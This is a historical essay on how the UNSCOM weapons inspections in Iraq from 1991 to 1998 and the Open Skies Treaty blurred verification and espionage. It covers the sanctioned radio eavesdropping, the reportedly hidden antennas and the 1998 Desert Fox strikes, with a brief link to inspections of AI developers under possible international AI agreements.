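# Inspections used for intelligence gathering: UNSCOM in Iraq, the Open Skies Treaty, and the testing of rivals' AI systems

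## How inspection differs from spying, and where the two overlap

From 1991 to 1998 the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) searched Iraq for weapons that the UN Security Council had forbidden it to keep. UNSCOM set up video cameras at weapons plants and research sites, and from March 1996, with Iraq's consent, a chain of radio relay stations carried the pictures to inspectors in Baghdad. Gellman (1999), citing unnamed officials and classified documents, reported in the *Washington Post* that the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives, and that they had hidden antennas in them to intercept the Iraqi army's communications without telling UNSCOM. Rolf Ekéus, the Swedish diplomat who headed UNSCOM when the relays went up, thought this could not be true, because Iraqi agents kept taking the stations apart and would have noticed. The State Department would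 neither confirm nor deny it.

Whoever is right about the antennas, any state that admits foreign inspectors shows them things it would otherwise hide, and it cannot be sure who else will benefit from what they see. This problem damaged both UNSCOM and the Treaty on Open Skies, under which the United States, Russia and a number of European states photographed each other's territory from the air. UNSCOM closed in 1999 amid charges of espionage, and both the United States and Russia left Open Skies after disputes over flights, images and who received them.

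### Why states verify, and what an inspector adds

Verification means checking whether a state keeps an agreement or obligation, using inspections, sensors, records or other evidence. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), lists three purposes: to detect violations, to deter them, and to let compliant states show that they comply. The handbook's standard is a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to act, rather than detection of every violation. Even a weak system has some deterrent value, because a state that cheats can never be certain of going unnoticed.

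*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that arms control agreements are rare partly because a rival allowed to check compliance can learn other things too. Two states may fail to agree on a limit even when both would be better off with one than with an arms race. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will arm in secret, but this is not enough on its own, because a state can remove that fear by giving its rival enough access to look.

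States can do much of their checking without permission, using satellites, aircraft and listening stations. Diplomats call these "national technical means", a phrase that UNIDIR admits is also a euphemism for everything a state's intelligence services know. Some treaties permit the use of these means only "in accordance with international law". Negotiators meant that wording to bar espionage, but they have tended to avoid defining the means themselves, so the boundary between verification and spying is blurred even without inspections. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit the building of capital ships, and Coe and Vaynman argue that they could do so without inspections because ordinary espionage was good enough to verify the limits. Since spying can also verify compliance, an intention to check compliance is not enough to distinguish inspection from spying.

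On-site inspection is a time-limited visit by people whom the host has let in to examine a place or an activity. It mostly adds information about what is under a roof. A satellite can count missile silos, particularly if the owner opens them on request, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to do in their strategic arms treaties. It cannot show what is in a laboratory's records or a closed container. Under the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles, inspectors could X-ray a missile canister to identify the type inside, and the two governments had the machine set so that it would not reveal sensitive design details. The last treaty in that line, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. According to Rakotoarimanga (2026), in *Emerging Technology and the Decline of Arms Control Verification*, its expiry removed the final binding transparency rules for US and Russian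 strategic nuclear forces.

An inspector differs from a spy mainly because the host knows about the inspection and the inspector accepts limits on it. In the normal pattern UNIDIR describes, the host sees the inspectors' names beforehand and may object to some of them, and its officials accompany the visit. The rules restrict what equipment the team may carry, what it may measure, where it may go and how long it may stay. The host gets a report at the end.

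Even so, according to the handbook, inspectors will "inevitably" gather information unrelated to the agreement. An inspector who visits a base to look at one weapon system walks past others, and one who visits a chemical factory that makes no weapons still learns something about its business. Governments know this and staff their teams accordingly. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, writes that US and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both sides accepted but did not advertise.

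### Five things that people call spying

Before the story of the hidden antennas came out, a reporter asked the Pentagon's spokesman, Kenneth Bacon, where he drew the line between spying and just gathering information. "I don't," he answered. "There's no need to." Mother Jones' *Clinton's Other War* (1999) reprinted the exchange. Richard Butler, the Australian diplomat who succeeded Ekéus at UNSCOM, denied outright to the *Boston Globe* that his inspectors were spies or had facilitated spying, in a remark the Institute for Public Accuracy later quoted. American officials, as TIME paraphrased them, conceded that they might have spied but insisted they did so only to help the inspectors.

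It is hard to say whether these three positions conflict, because the word covers several different acts. Five terms, each with its own test, distinguish these acts.

- *Intelligence support* is information or equipment that a state's intelligence service gives to inspectors, with their knowledge, for their mandate. The test is whether the leaders of the inspection body knew about the help and authorised it for their own task.
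- *By-product intelligence* is information outside the mandate that somebody picks up while collecting information inside it. The test is what came in: would an honest inspector, doing only the job, have seen or heard it too?
- *Covert use of inspection cover* is spying by people or equipment that a state has placed in an inspection body without that body's knowledge. The test is whether the body's leaders knew what the person or device was really there to do.
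- *Secondary use* is the use of lawfully collected inspection data for another purpose, such as choosing military targets. The test is what the holder did with the data afterwards, however proper the collection was.
- *Onward sharing* is the passing of inspection data to a state or body that has no right to it. The test is whether everyone who ended up with the data was on the list of those entitled to receive it.

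A single operation can fall under several of these terms. Lippman and Gellman described one in a January 1999 *Washington Post* article, which Klevnas reprinted in *Simple summary of UNSCOM and spying*. In 1996 UNSCOM's chairman, Ekéus, approved a plan for inspectors to carry commercial radio scanners around Iraq, and analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States worked on the recordings. This was intelligence support, because Ekéus had agreed to it and wanted to learn how Iraq was hiding its weapons. But the Iraqi units that hid weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and they used the same encrypted frequencies for both jobs, so the eavesdroppers could not avoid collecting by-product intelligence about Saddam's security.

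Washington gave UNSCOM the material it considered relevant to the weapons search and kept other material, some of which might have helped to destabilise the Iraqi government. Officials told Lippman and Gellman that this material had been of little use in the campaign against Saddam, which suggests that someone had tried to use it for that purpose.

The hidden antennas, unlike the radio scanning, would be a covert use of inspection cover. Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*, a 1999 news report in *Arms Control Today*, distinguishes the two because the antenna operation went on without UNSCOM's knowledge and was meant to gather information unrelated to UNSCOM's mandate. The Clinton administration confirmed the interception of the security services' coded radio traffic but declined to comment on the antennas. Butler could have denied in good faith that UNSCOM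 spied even if the antenna story was entirely true, since this kind of spying depends on the inspection body not knowing about it.

An inspector can share findings onward simply by telephoning his government. Ekéus told Gellman that on one of the first controversial inspections, in 1991, American team leaders reported their findings straight to Washington, and that he objected strongly and stopped it. Debriefing inspectors after they return home is a harder case. A senior US official said in January 1999 that the Americans on UNSCOM's teams had worked for UNSCOM and had not reported separately, "but afterwards, of course," the government debriefed them. If an inspector on loan from a government tells it about an air-defence site he happened to drive past, he is passing on by-product intelligence, which is onward sharing unless the rules entitle that government to hear it. UNIDIR notes that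 inspectors from international verification bodies are usually under a legal duty not to reveal sensitive information, but it is not obvious how anyone would enforce that duty when an official talks to his own employer.

By-product intelligence is probably the hardest of the five to classify, because a state can seek it deliberately. Some treaties allow a party to demand a special inspection of a site where it suspects a violation, and the party can use that demand as a pretext to look at something else in the building. As of 2003, UNIDIR knew of no such abuse. Still, because it is possible, a state's claim that it saw something only by chance is a weaker defence if that state also chose where the inspectors went.

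Secondary use can be a problem even when no one lies or exceeds the mandate. Vaynman gives the example of an agreement not to deploy some weapon at military bases. To verify it, the other side has to know where the bases are, and in a war it could use that information to choose targets. Narrower sensors and stricter escorts can keep irrelevant secrets out of an inspector's sight, but they do not help when the information needed for verification is itself dangerous to reveal.

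### An imposed inspection and a reciprocal one

The Security Council provided for UNSCOM in Resolution 687 of April 1991, after a US-led coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait. The resolution required Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons and its missiles with a range of more than 150 kilometres. The International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with the nuclear programme alongside UNSCOM. The resolution invoked Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows the Security Council to authorise force. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Iraq*, inspectors could enter any site without notice, copy documents and install monitoring equipment. Iraq at first rejected these terms, then accepted them in May 1991 under heavy pressure from the Security Council. UNSCOM withdrew its inspectors in December 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and they never went back. A year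 later the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body.

After the Cold War ended, the United States, Canada, Russia and other European and former Soviet states signed the Open Skies Treaty in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. UNIDIR's *Open Skies* dates its entry into force to 1 January 2002. Each party accepted unarmed observation flights over its whole territory, with agreed sensors, and in return could fly over the others and obtain the images. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Intelligence and Security Implications of the Treaty on Open Skies* (1993) points out that this was not arms control in the traditional sense, since the treaty set no weapons limits for the flights to verify. The flights let governments see for themselves what their neighbours' forces were doing. The committee still found them very similar to cooperative verification, with much the same worries about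 protecting secrets, and that similarity is what matters when comparing inspection with spying. The United States left the treaty in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

The main difference between UNSCOM and Open Skies is that the Security Council imposed inspection on a defeated Iraq, while the parties to Open Skies agreed to it and could inspect one another on the same terms. Iraq had no right to inspect other countries in return. If it thought the inspectors were spying, it could complain or obstruct them, but obstruction brought the threat of bombing. An Open Skies party could respond to an unwelcome flight with one of its own, or leave the treaty if that was not enough.

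The difference also affects which of the five practices is likely to cause trouble. To use inspections as cover for spying, a state needs an independent body whose reputation it can exploit, such as UNSCOM. Open Skies had no such body between the parties. Each government openly flew over the other to gather its own information, with the other's representatives on board, so disputes were more likely to be about where the images went and what the recipients did with them. The drafters evidently expected this, since the treaty allows the parties to use the data only for the treaty's purposes. The Senate committee reports that the drafters adopted this restriction partly to keep the images from terrorist organisations.

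In 1999 the State Department's spokesman, James Rubin, used the same difference as a defence. He told Gellman that Iraq was unique because other arms control arrangements are voluntary, and that nobody need treat UNSCOM as a precedent for them. He had a point, because terms forced on a defeated state are poor evidence of what equals would accept. But voluntary arrangements may well be more fragile, since a state that volunteered for inspection can withdraw when it suspects misuse, which Iraq could not lawfully do. Springer reports that Ekéus, Butler and the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, all feared that the charges against the United States would make later agreements harder to verify.

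*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists some checks that a state could make alone, such as satellite searches for data centres, and others that would require access, including inspections of AI developers with interviews, document audits and possibly code reviews. If rival states agreed to test each other's AI systems, the arrangement would presumably be voluntary, as Open Skies was, but the testers might work as close to the host's secrets as UNSCOM's inspectors did.

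## How UNSCOM came to rely on national intelligence and was used for eavesdropping, 1991–1998

The Security Council set out UNSCOM's job in three resolutions during 1991. Resolution 687, in April, required Iraq to declare and give up its forbidden weapons, and required UNSCOM to check the declaration on the ground. By August the inspectors had found omissions in Iraq's declaration. Resolution 707 then demanded full disclosure and gave UNSCOM the right to fly over any part of the country. Resolution 715, in October, approved a plan for open-ended monitoring of factories and laboratories to prevent Iraq from secretly rebuilding what it had lost. Inspectors could enter sites without notice, take samples and send them abroad for analysis.

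None of the three resolutions gave UNSCOM an intelligence service, and at first it did not seem to need one. In Yale-UN Oral History's *Rolf Ekeus* (2000), Ekéus describes his task as setting up the organisation, recruiting staff and working out its tasks from Resolution 687. The resolution's drafters expected Iraq to hand over a full list for UNSCOM to verify. Yale-UN Oral History's *Scott Ritter* (1998), an interview with the inspector who later ran UNSCOM's eavesdropping, describes how soon that expectation proved wrong. Ritter had been a US Marine intelligence officer and had inspected Soviet missile sites under the 1987 treaty. He joined UNSCOM in September 1991, after Iraq had shown that summer that it meant to keep a good part of its arsenal.

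Finding weapons that Iraq had left off its list was a different job from verifying the list, because UNSCOM had to know where to look. Its right to go anywhere did not help with that. In 1998 the US defence secretary, William Cohen, compared the task to sending 20 or 30 people into New England, New York, Pennsylvania and New Jersey to find evidence of chemical weapons. Mylroie (1998), in *UNSCOM, the US, and Iraq's Proscribed Weapons*, an issue of a newsletter that pressed for a harder line on Iraq, reprinted the remark as proof that the Clinton administration was playing down the inspections, but the comparison was a fair description of the problem.

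UNSCOM hired Ritter to set up an Information Assessment Unit at UN headquarters in New York. The unit received information from governments, kept it safe and prepared it for inspection planners. TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999) states that UNSCOM never had an intelligence section, which is right in the sense that this unit was set up to handle information from others. Butler counted 40 or more nations that contributed to UNSCOM's work, but the supply of information was uneven. As early as June 1992, The Washington Post's *Nuclear Needles in an Iraqi Haystack* (1992) reported that the inspectors' success had always depended on intelligence, such as a defector's tip or a satellite photograph, and that they were running out of leads.

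### Inspectors on loan

UNSCOM borrowed most of its inspectors from governments. According to Ritter, the United States nearly ran some of the inspections in the first year. American officials would produce satellite pictures of vehicles on the move and tell UNSCOM how many people to send and how to organise them. Ekéus told Gellman that in the same period he had to stop American team leaders from reporting straight to Washington. Ritter says UNSCOM began to choose its own targets, teams and timing in 1992. He counts himself among those who fought for this, so he has some stake in the account, but it fits what Ekéus remembered.

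UNSCOM chose its own teams but still depended on the governments that supplied them. Its planners listed the specialists an inspection required, such as linguists, bomb-disposal experts and missile engineers, and asked who in the world was best in each field. According to Ritter, the answer was usually an American or a Briton. The important posts tended to go to those two countries, and UNSCOM shared out the lesser ones to maintain a national balance.

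Ritter's employment shows how hard it was to separate UN inspectors from people working for a government. The UN paid him from September 1991 to February 1994. When he returned in July 1995 to work with Israeli intelligence and run UNSCOM's most sensitive operations, new UN staffing rules prevented UNSCOM from hiring him, so the US Department of Defense paid him on a contract that was up for renewal every six months. UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, was on loan from the State Department, as he said in Yale-UN Oral History's *Interview with Charles Duelfer* (2000).

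Each inspector signed an agreement that whatever they learned belonged to UNSCOM, and that they would not report to their governments without the chairman's permission. Ekéus knew that a missile expert on a government's payroll could hardly refuse to talk to his employer, so he told governments that he would approve such reporting as long as they were open with him about it. Ritter thought this naive. By his account, every inspector provided by a government gave that government a private debriefing afterwards, and so did many of the academics and industrial experts.

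Ritter did not much mind this when the government involved was friendly, but he objected when Russians did it. He said that Russian embassy officials in Baghdad visited UNSCOM's offices to debrief Russian inspectors, then passed what they heard to Tariq Aziz, Iraq's deputy prime minister. His evidence seems to have come mainly from American and British security reports, and neither government was neutral. He said that some Russians, including Nikita Smidovich, one of his closest colleagues, did not pass anything on.

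The United States, Britain, Canada and Australia ran some of the debriefing through an office in Bahrain, where inspectors gathered before flying to Baghdad. They called it Gateway, after the American centres that had prepared inspectors for visits to the Soviet Union. Its staff gave teams sensitive information before a mission. Afterwards they arranged debriefings and sent the results to the four capitals, whose analysts returned their conclusions to UNSCOM. Gateway was therefore designed to pass intelligence in both directions. A British government inquiry in 2004 also described it as coordinating briefings and debriefings, so its role in these does not depend on Ritter's word. The operation was not much of a secret, since the Iraqi embassy stood just across a lagoon from the building.

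Very few people supervised this work. The commission had 21 members, who met twice a year and, in Ritter's view, had no say in operations. Ekéus listened to them politely and did as he had planned. He cleared sensitive operations with UNSCOM's legal adviser, John Scott, who judged whether the Security Council's resolutions covered them. Ritter says that Butler consulted Scott less often. By the time he said so, Ritter objected to how Butler ran UNSCOM, so this claim and his harsher remarks about Butler need caution. Even so, the structure he describes left nearly everything to the chairman's judgement.

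### The U-2 and the Israeli photo interpreters

From August 1991 the United States lent UNSCOM a U-2, a high-altitude reconnaissance aircraft. The Information Assessment Unit drew up lists of targets and sent them to the State Department, which gave them to the Pentagon. The US Air Force flew the missions from Taif in Saudi Arabia and sent the film to Washington, where American analysts studied it and gave UNSCOM prints and written reports. The United States paid for all of it, and Ritter put total American support, including Gateway, at tens of millions of dollars a year.

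UNSCOM decided where the U-2 flew, but the United States saw all the film first, including images unrelated to forbidden weapons. It could therefore gather other intelligence as a by-product of the flights without breaking any rules. The United States also limited what UNSCOM could do with the pictures. Inspectors were not supposed to carry U-2 prints into Iraq, though Ritter and other chief inspectors did so when they could not find a site without one. The rules for satellite pictures were stricter. American officials took them back after showing them to inspectors, and at first showed them only to Americans. After UNSCOM's staff threatened to close Gateway over the Americans-only restriction, UNSCOM decided who needed to see the pictures, sometimes including French and Russian inspectors.

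Later UNSCOM obtained the rolls of film as well as the prints and brought in photo interpreters from other countries. By 1995 it had decided that American analysis was of limited use. The analysts were good at watching fixed installations, but UNSCOM thought Iraq was moving weapons parts in trucks and hiding them in villages and on farms. Israel, which Iraq had attacked with missiles in 1991, had the most experience of tracking small moving targets.

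In April 1991 Ekéus wrote to UN member states asking what they knew about Iraq's weapons, and Israel answered with a three-page memo. Israel then sent its information to Washington, hoping the Americans would pass it on to UNSCOM. Ritter explained that American rules on intelligence from third countries allowed this only if the Americans could confirm the information from their own sources, so it piled up. In 1994 Israeli experts began to meet UNSCOM directly, and that October Ekéus sent Ritter, Smidovich and a German colleague to Israel to propose closer cooperation. Ekéus had told Ritter, "If this gets out, we're dead," as Ritter recalled four years later in an interview for a public archive.

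Ritter would not say exactly what he asked the Israelis for. They rejected some of his requests in December 1994 as too dangerous for both sides, but it is unclear whether those requests already included eavesdropping. They agreed to study U-2 film with UNSCOM. The film gave them an excuse to meet, and when an Israeli interpreter noticed something in a picture, his superiors could decide to release related intelligence. The joint work began in July 1995.

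People later disputed whether Ritter should have taken the film to Israel. Ritter says that the chairman and the US government both approved it. The Justice Department looked into allegations that he had given Israel classified information without permission. The Washington Institute, an American think tank, published an account saying that he had handled the material as UNSCOM's chairman instructed. If that is correct, the chairman had the authority to share the film and this was not onward sharing. Iraq still protested, which is understandable given that a UN body had photographed its territory to disarm it and a hostile country was studying the photographs.

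### The guards who hid the weapons

UNSCOM knew almost from the start that Iraq was hiding things, but until 1994 it could not say who was hiding them. The Israeli papers named organisations and people. Over the next few years Ritter's team pieced together what it called the concealment mechanism. According to Ritter, Saddam's personal secretary, Abed Hamid Mahmoud, picked small groups of trusted men, often three at a time, and made each group responsible for hiding one programme. The groups did not know of one another. They could call on the Special Republican Guard for trucks and for soldiers, who did not know what they were moving.

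In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, defected to Jordan. According to TIME, he told the CIA that the Special Republican Guard and the Special Security Organization ran the concealment and also served as Saddam's personal and palace guards. UNSCOM therefore had evidence implicating the same people from both Israeli papers and a member of Saddam's own family. Saddam needed people he could trust completely to hide things from foreign inspectors, so it is unsurprising that he used the units that already protected him.

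The spying controversy arose from this overlap, which the units made worse by using the same encrypted radio frequencies for both jobs. A receiver tuned to one of these frequencies picks up everything on it, and nobody can tell whether a message concerns a missile part or the president's plans until someone has decoded and translated it. Whoever does the decoding therefore reads both kinds of message. Officials told Lippman and Gellman in January 1999 that penetrating one activity amounted to penetrating the other.

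Ekéus told the two reporters that early in 1997 he had briefed members of the Security Council on the overlap and warned them that the search for weapons might also produce information useful for tracking Saddam. At least some governments on the Council therefore knew of the problem about two years before newspapers reported it.

Ritter used more than radio to study the Special Republican Guard. To show that it had moved forbidden material, he had to learn its normal routine and then look for days when it departed from that routine, so he read its logbooks. When an interviewer read out Iraq's list of complaints, which included studying maps of unit movements, methods of encipherment and telephone networks, Ritter said he had done all of it and more. He insisted that he had no interest in the guard for its own sake. He said he refused to file his full reports because they contained such details,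 and would show them only to the chairman. But when the chairman authorised it, he discussed what he had learned about the guard with Israeli, American and British experts, and he agreed that their governments would have found it valuable.

Ritter also described making concessions to the Iraqis. At the defence ministry in March 1998, he first got them to concede that he could go anywhere, then agreed to keep his inspectors out of the minister's office and to send only three people into another area. This was an early, improvised form of managed access. It protected the minister's dignity and perhaps some of his papers, but it did not affect his colleagues' recording of radio signals.

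### The eavesdropping that UNSCOM approved

After Kamel's defection UNSCOM adopted a more aggressive method of inspection called "Shake the Tree". Mylroie dates the first such inspection to March 1996, when Iraqi guards held the inspectors up for hours before letting them in. UNSCOM wanted to provoke the concealment units into acting and then watch them. Ritter would fly into Baghdad with a large team, and the Iraqis would go on alert. He would tell the Iraqis to be ready at eight the next morning, but not where he was going. Most of his own inspectors did not know the destination either until they opened sealed envelopes when the convoy was already on the road.

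Other inspectors around the area noted licence plates, when vehicles passed, and who picked up a radio and when. If a missile official spoke into a handset just as someone across town answered one, the two were probably talking to each other, and UNSCOM wanted to know why. Ritter's teams sometimes provoked a reaction at a place where they were sure there was nothing to find, to see what an ordinary response looked like. The inspection had become partly a test of how the Iraqi security services reacted, and it worked far better if someone could also hear what they were saying.

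Ritter had suggested this during a visit to Israel in 1995, when he proposed that Israeli intelligence lend the inspectors recorders and commercial scanners, which search across radio frequencies. Ekéus approved the "special collection missions" in 1996. TIME reports that inspectors carried the equipment in backpacks and that it came from the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. The magazine may have named the wrong agency, since Ritter describes dealing with Israeli military intelligence.

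The inspectors soon worked out which frequencies the security units used and could record the messages. Because the messages were encrypted, couriers took the tapes to analysts in Israel and Britain, and later to the United States. Lippman and Gellman list the speakers as the National Monitoring Directorate, the Special Security Organization, the Special Republican Guard and part of the president's office. Some of the messages warned weapons sites that inspectors were coming or told them to hide things. Most of the rest was of no interest to UNSCOM. The British, who worked through thousands of hours of Arabic conversation, reckoned that 99 per cent of it was useless.

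UNSCOM got the decoded warnings long after the inspections they referred to had ended. Ritter said that Iraq's standard procedure was to clear a site within 15 minutes, and according to the Washington Institute account, Iraq changed its concealment methods every 30 days. The recordings therefore could not lead a team to a truck, but UNSCOM learned from them how the hiding worked. Ritter claimed no more than this for his inspections in general. Asked about Iraq's boast that his teams had never found a weapon, he conceded the point and said that they had shown how, where and by whom things were being hidden.

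Ritter was a very talkative insider, but he never mentioned the scanners in that interview, which he gave in October 1998. When the interviewer asked about a newspaper report that Israel had helped him break a code, he said he had been speaking figuratively and could not discuss sources and methods. Ten weeks later Lippman and Gellman reported that Unit 8200, Israel's code-breaking organisation, had been decoding UNSCOM's tapes and supplying complete transcripts. Ritter's answer was careful but not false, because he had denied only that the phrase meant cryptography in that particular conversation.

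In March 1998 the United States took over the eavesdropping. American officials said this was to protect the inspectors, one of whom could have been killed if the Iraqis had searched his backpack. They said that Ekéus and Butler had both worried about this. According to TIME, the British had also grown tired of the work. Ritter accused Washington of pressing Britain and Israel to withdraw so that it alone would have the intelligence. These explanations are compatible, since the danger was real and the new arrangement did give Washington sole control.

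Automatic receivers replaced the backpacks. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts and decodes communications for the US government, had them built into harmless-looking objects. Agents of the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency installed them in Baghdad while posing as UNSCOM staff, according to TIME. The intercepted signals left Iraq by satellite link and went on to NSA headquarters at Fort Meade, Maryland. Butler knew about the operation, so it was still intelligence support, though it is less clear whether he knew exactly who installed the equipment.

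Washington now made several decisions that had previously been spread among three countries and UNSCOM itself. The NSA chose what to record, because the receivers followed only the frequencies that interested it. It also chose what to decode first and what to hand over. Israel had supplied whole transcripts, but the NSA returned "tear line" versions, which put the sensitive material above a line and a version fit for outsiders below it. Outsiders get only the lower part.

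Only Butler, a diplomat, and Duelfer, an official on loan from the State Department, could see even these partial transcripts. Ritter, who had thought of the eavesdropping, could not. American officials cited his marriage to a Russian and the Justice Department's investigation, which they feared would give Saddam propaganda against UNSCOM. Whether or not excluding him was justified, UNSCOM must have lost something by it. Ritter told his interviewer that UNSCOM's great strength was understanding information that meant nothing to others, because its specialists knew the Iraqi programmes in detail. Those specialists did not see the transcripts.

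American officials maintained that they gave UNSCOM everything relevant to its work, but UNSCOM could not check this. Some of its staff thought the NSA was slowing the decoding on purpose to hide how good its system was. At one point the suspicion grew so strong that US officials arranged a visit to Fort Meade to let UNSCOM inspect the raw material. UNSCOM could examine only the recordings it was shown, and could not tell from them which frequencies the receivers had skipped. It also had no right to search Fort Meade for withheld material, as it could search sites in Iraq.

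In the same months, the Clinton administration was limiting the inspections that might have used the intercepts. Mylroie, summarising the *Washington Post*'s reporting of October 1998, describes a spring policy review in which the administration decided to slow UNSCOM's most controversial work, because a blocked inspection might oblige the United States to go to war. Ritter says that before he resigned in August, American officials told him he could investigate Iraqi concealment only if he had hard intelligence. When he said he had some, they told him it was not a good time. If his account is accurate, Washington largely controlled both the evidence needed for an inspection and the decision whether to hold one.

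UNSCOM's secrecy also hurt it at the Security Council. Ritter said that by the end it had become so secretive that it could not share its data even with the Council that had created it. When Iraq blocked a team and called the inspection a provocation, UNSCOM could reply only in general terms that it had reasons to be there. Three of the Council's permanent members, France, Russia and China, were by then unsympathetic. Because UNSCOM did not trust them with the details, they had little reason to back it.

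Accounts differ on how the operation ended. TIME reports that UNSCOM personnel carried the receivers out in their baggage when they left in December 1998. Lippman and Gellman saw signs a few weeks later that the monitoring had continued. Both could be true if the United States had other ways of listening. Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, hinted that it did when he said it had formidable intelligence capabilities in Iraq "with or without UNSCOM".

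### The antennas that UNSCOM reportedly did not know about

The other operation grew out of the permanent monitoring under Resolution 715, which was separate from the surprise inspections. UNSCOM monitored more than 300 sites, some of them by video camera. At first, inspectors had to travel to the sites to collect the tapes, but the radio relay introduced in March 1996 made those trips unnecessary. Because the radio signals faded with distance and could not pass through hills, the system needed repeater stations to receive them and send them on to the next station.

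Gellman reported in March 1999 that the antennas hidden in these stations picked up the Iraqi military's microwave links. Armies and telephone companies use microwaves to send many conversations at once in a narrow beam between towers. The beam is hard to pick up from far away, so an eavesdropper does best with a receiver near its path. A repeater station is good cover for a receiver because it has to have a long line of sight, it has its own power supply, and an antenna on it looks normal.

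If the report is accurate, this operation differed from the scanners in more than the equipment. The hidden antennas collected the Iraqi army's ordinary communications, not those of the units UNSCOM suspected of hiding weapons, so nobody could call the collection an unavoidable by-product. Iraq had agreed to the stations on the understanding that they carried pictures of its factories. UNSCOM got nothing from the operation, although its name was on the equipment. The table compares the hidden antennas with the two stages of eavesdropping that UNSCOM knew about.

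| | Portable scanners, 1996–97 | Automatic receivers, from March 1998 | Antennas in relay stations, reportedly from March 1996 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it | Ekéus | The US government, with Butler's knowledge | US intelligence, according to Gellman |
| Who in UNSCOM knew | The chairman and a small circle | Butler, Duelfer and a few others | Nobody, according to Gellman |
| Target | Radio traffic of the units that hid weapons and guarded Saddam | The same units, on frequencies that the NSA selected | Microwave links of the Iraqi military |
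| Who received the recordings | Analysts in Israel and Britain, later also the United States | The NSA | US intelligence |
| Use to UNSCOM | An understanding of Iraq's methods, too late to catch anyone in the act | Partial transcripts for two people | None |
| State of the evidence | US officials confirmed it | US officials confirmed it, but its purpose is in dispute | Unnamed sources and documents; the US government declined to comment |

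Most of the American officials who acknowledged the scanners and automatic receivers did so anonymously. They were trying to rebut a worse charge, that the United States had used UNSCOM to try to bring Saddam down, and it suited them to call the extra intelligence a bonus of little value. Their admission of the eavesdropping is still good evidence, because it was awkward for them and contradicted what the government had been saying until that week. Ekéus, speaking under his own name, supports the part about the overlap. The claim that Washington passed on everything relevant has no such support.

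The evidence for the hidden antennas is weaker. CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*, published the same day as the report of the antennas, noted that the report relied on unidentified government employees and documents. A White House spokesman, David Leavy, acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence and said that everything it did was meant to support UNSCOM, but he would not discuss whether it had kept UNSCOM in the dark. His refusal does not settle the question, because a government might refuse either to hide something or because it never discusses such matters.

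Other evidence is consistent with this account but doesn't prove it. The Institute for Palestine Studies' *Wednesday, January 6, 1999*, a daily chronology compiled from the press, records that American officials admitted US spies had worked undercover on UNSCOM's teams for three years, but denied that the United States directed UNSCOM's intelligence work. The relay stations went up roughly three years before January 1999, but the scanners came into use at about the same time, so the admission may refer only to the operation that Ekéus had approved. Ritter's later charge of CIA infiltration, reported in Frontline's *Spying on Saddam*, is just as general.

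Ekéus's reason for doubt, that Iraqi agents kept taking the stations apart, carries some weight, because Iraq would have had good reason to display any extra equipment they found. But TIME describes American technicians who specialised in hiding receivers inside ordinary objects, including commercial electrical equipment. Searchers who had never seen the original design might have missed a part that looked as if it belonged in a radio station. Ekéus was also in a better position to know how often the Iraqis interfered with the stations than what was inside them, since on Gellman's account the Americans who built them took care to keep that from UNSCOM.

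## The 1998 bombing, the 1999 press reports and the end of UNSCOM

Iraq stopped UNSCOM's inspections five months before the press reports that did most to discredit them. On 3 August 1998 Butler met Tariq Aziz in Baghdad to review a programme of work they had agreed in June. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's official investigation of the 2003 war, Aziz insisted that Butler tell the Security Council at once that Iraq had no banned weapons left. Butler refused, and the talks ended.

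Two days later Iraq's leaders suspended cooperation but let UNSCOM keep monitoring sites Iraq had already declared. Their statement accused UNSCOM of spying and asked the Security Council to restructure it. They wanted a new governing bureau on which the five permanent members would have equal numbers and take turns as chair. They also wanted the main office moved from New York to Geneva or Vienna, away from American influence.

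Iraq's main grievance, though, was sanctions. The UN was supposed to lift its oil embargo once inspectors reported that Iraq had disarmed, but Iraq claimed that the United States would never allow it. Iraq had some grounds for this claim. Jeremy Greenstock, then Britain's ambassador to the UN, told the inquiry that the Council had come close that summer to agreeing that Iraq was no longer pursuing nuclear weapons. The United States blocked the finding because Iraq had not met every detailed requirement.

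On 31 October Iraq stopped the monitoring as well, but it left UNSCOM's cameras in place and did not ask the monitoring teams to leave. That day President Clinton signed the Iraq Liberation Act, which made it American policy to support efforts to remove Saddam Hussein. Butler pulled his staff out on 10 November, and the United States and Britain prepared to bomb. They called off the strikes on 14 November, shortly before the first was due, when Aziz wrote that Iraq would cooperate again. The inspectors returned three days later.

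Butler reported on 15 December that Iraq had not kept its promise. It had withheld documents, and inspectors had found one former security headquarters empty. Mohamed ElBaradei, whose International Atomic Energy Agency handled the nuclear side, reported that Iraq had given him the cooperation he needed. Overnight an American diplomat told Annan that the United States was asking its own people to leave Iraq, and Butler, on advice, ordered his inspectors out. The bombing began on 16 December while the Security Council was still discussing the two reports. As FAIR, an American media-watch group, has pointed out, Butler withdrew the inspectors, though the press later often reported wrongly that Iraq had expelled them.

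After the strikes, Iraq refused to discuss letting monitors return until the UN lifted sanctions, according to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* (1999).

### What the target list shows

The attack, Operation Desert Fox, lasted about 70 hours. Clinton and the British prime minister, Tony Blair, said it was meant to reduce Iraq's ability to make and use weapons of mass destruction and to threaten its neighbours. A month later, Arkin (1999) argued in the *Washington Post* article *Desert Fox Delivery Precision Undermined Its Purpose* that the list of 100 targets pointed to a different purpose.

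Arkin, an independent defence analyst, counted 49 targets that belonged to the regime, such as palaces, secret police offices and guards' barracks. Another 35 were part of the air defences, which attackers usually hit first to protect their aircraft. Only 13 were chemical, biological or missile facilities, and the other three were Republican Guard bases in the south. The table printed with his article uses the military's categories and lists 34 air defence targets and 12 weapons facilities.

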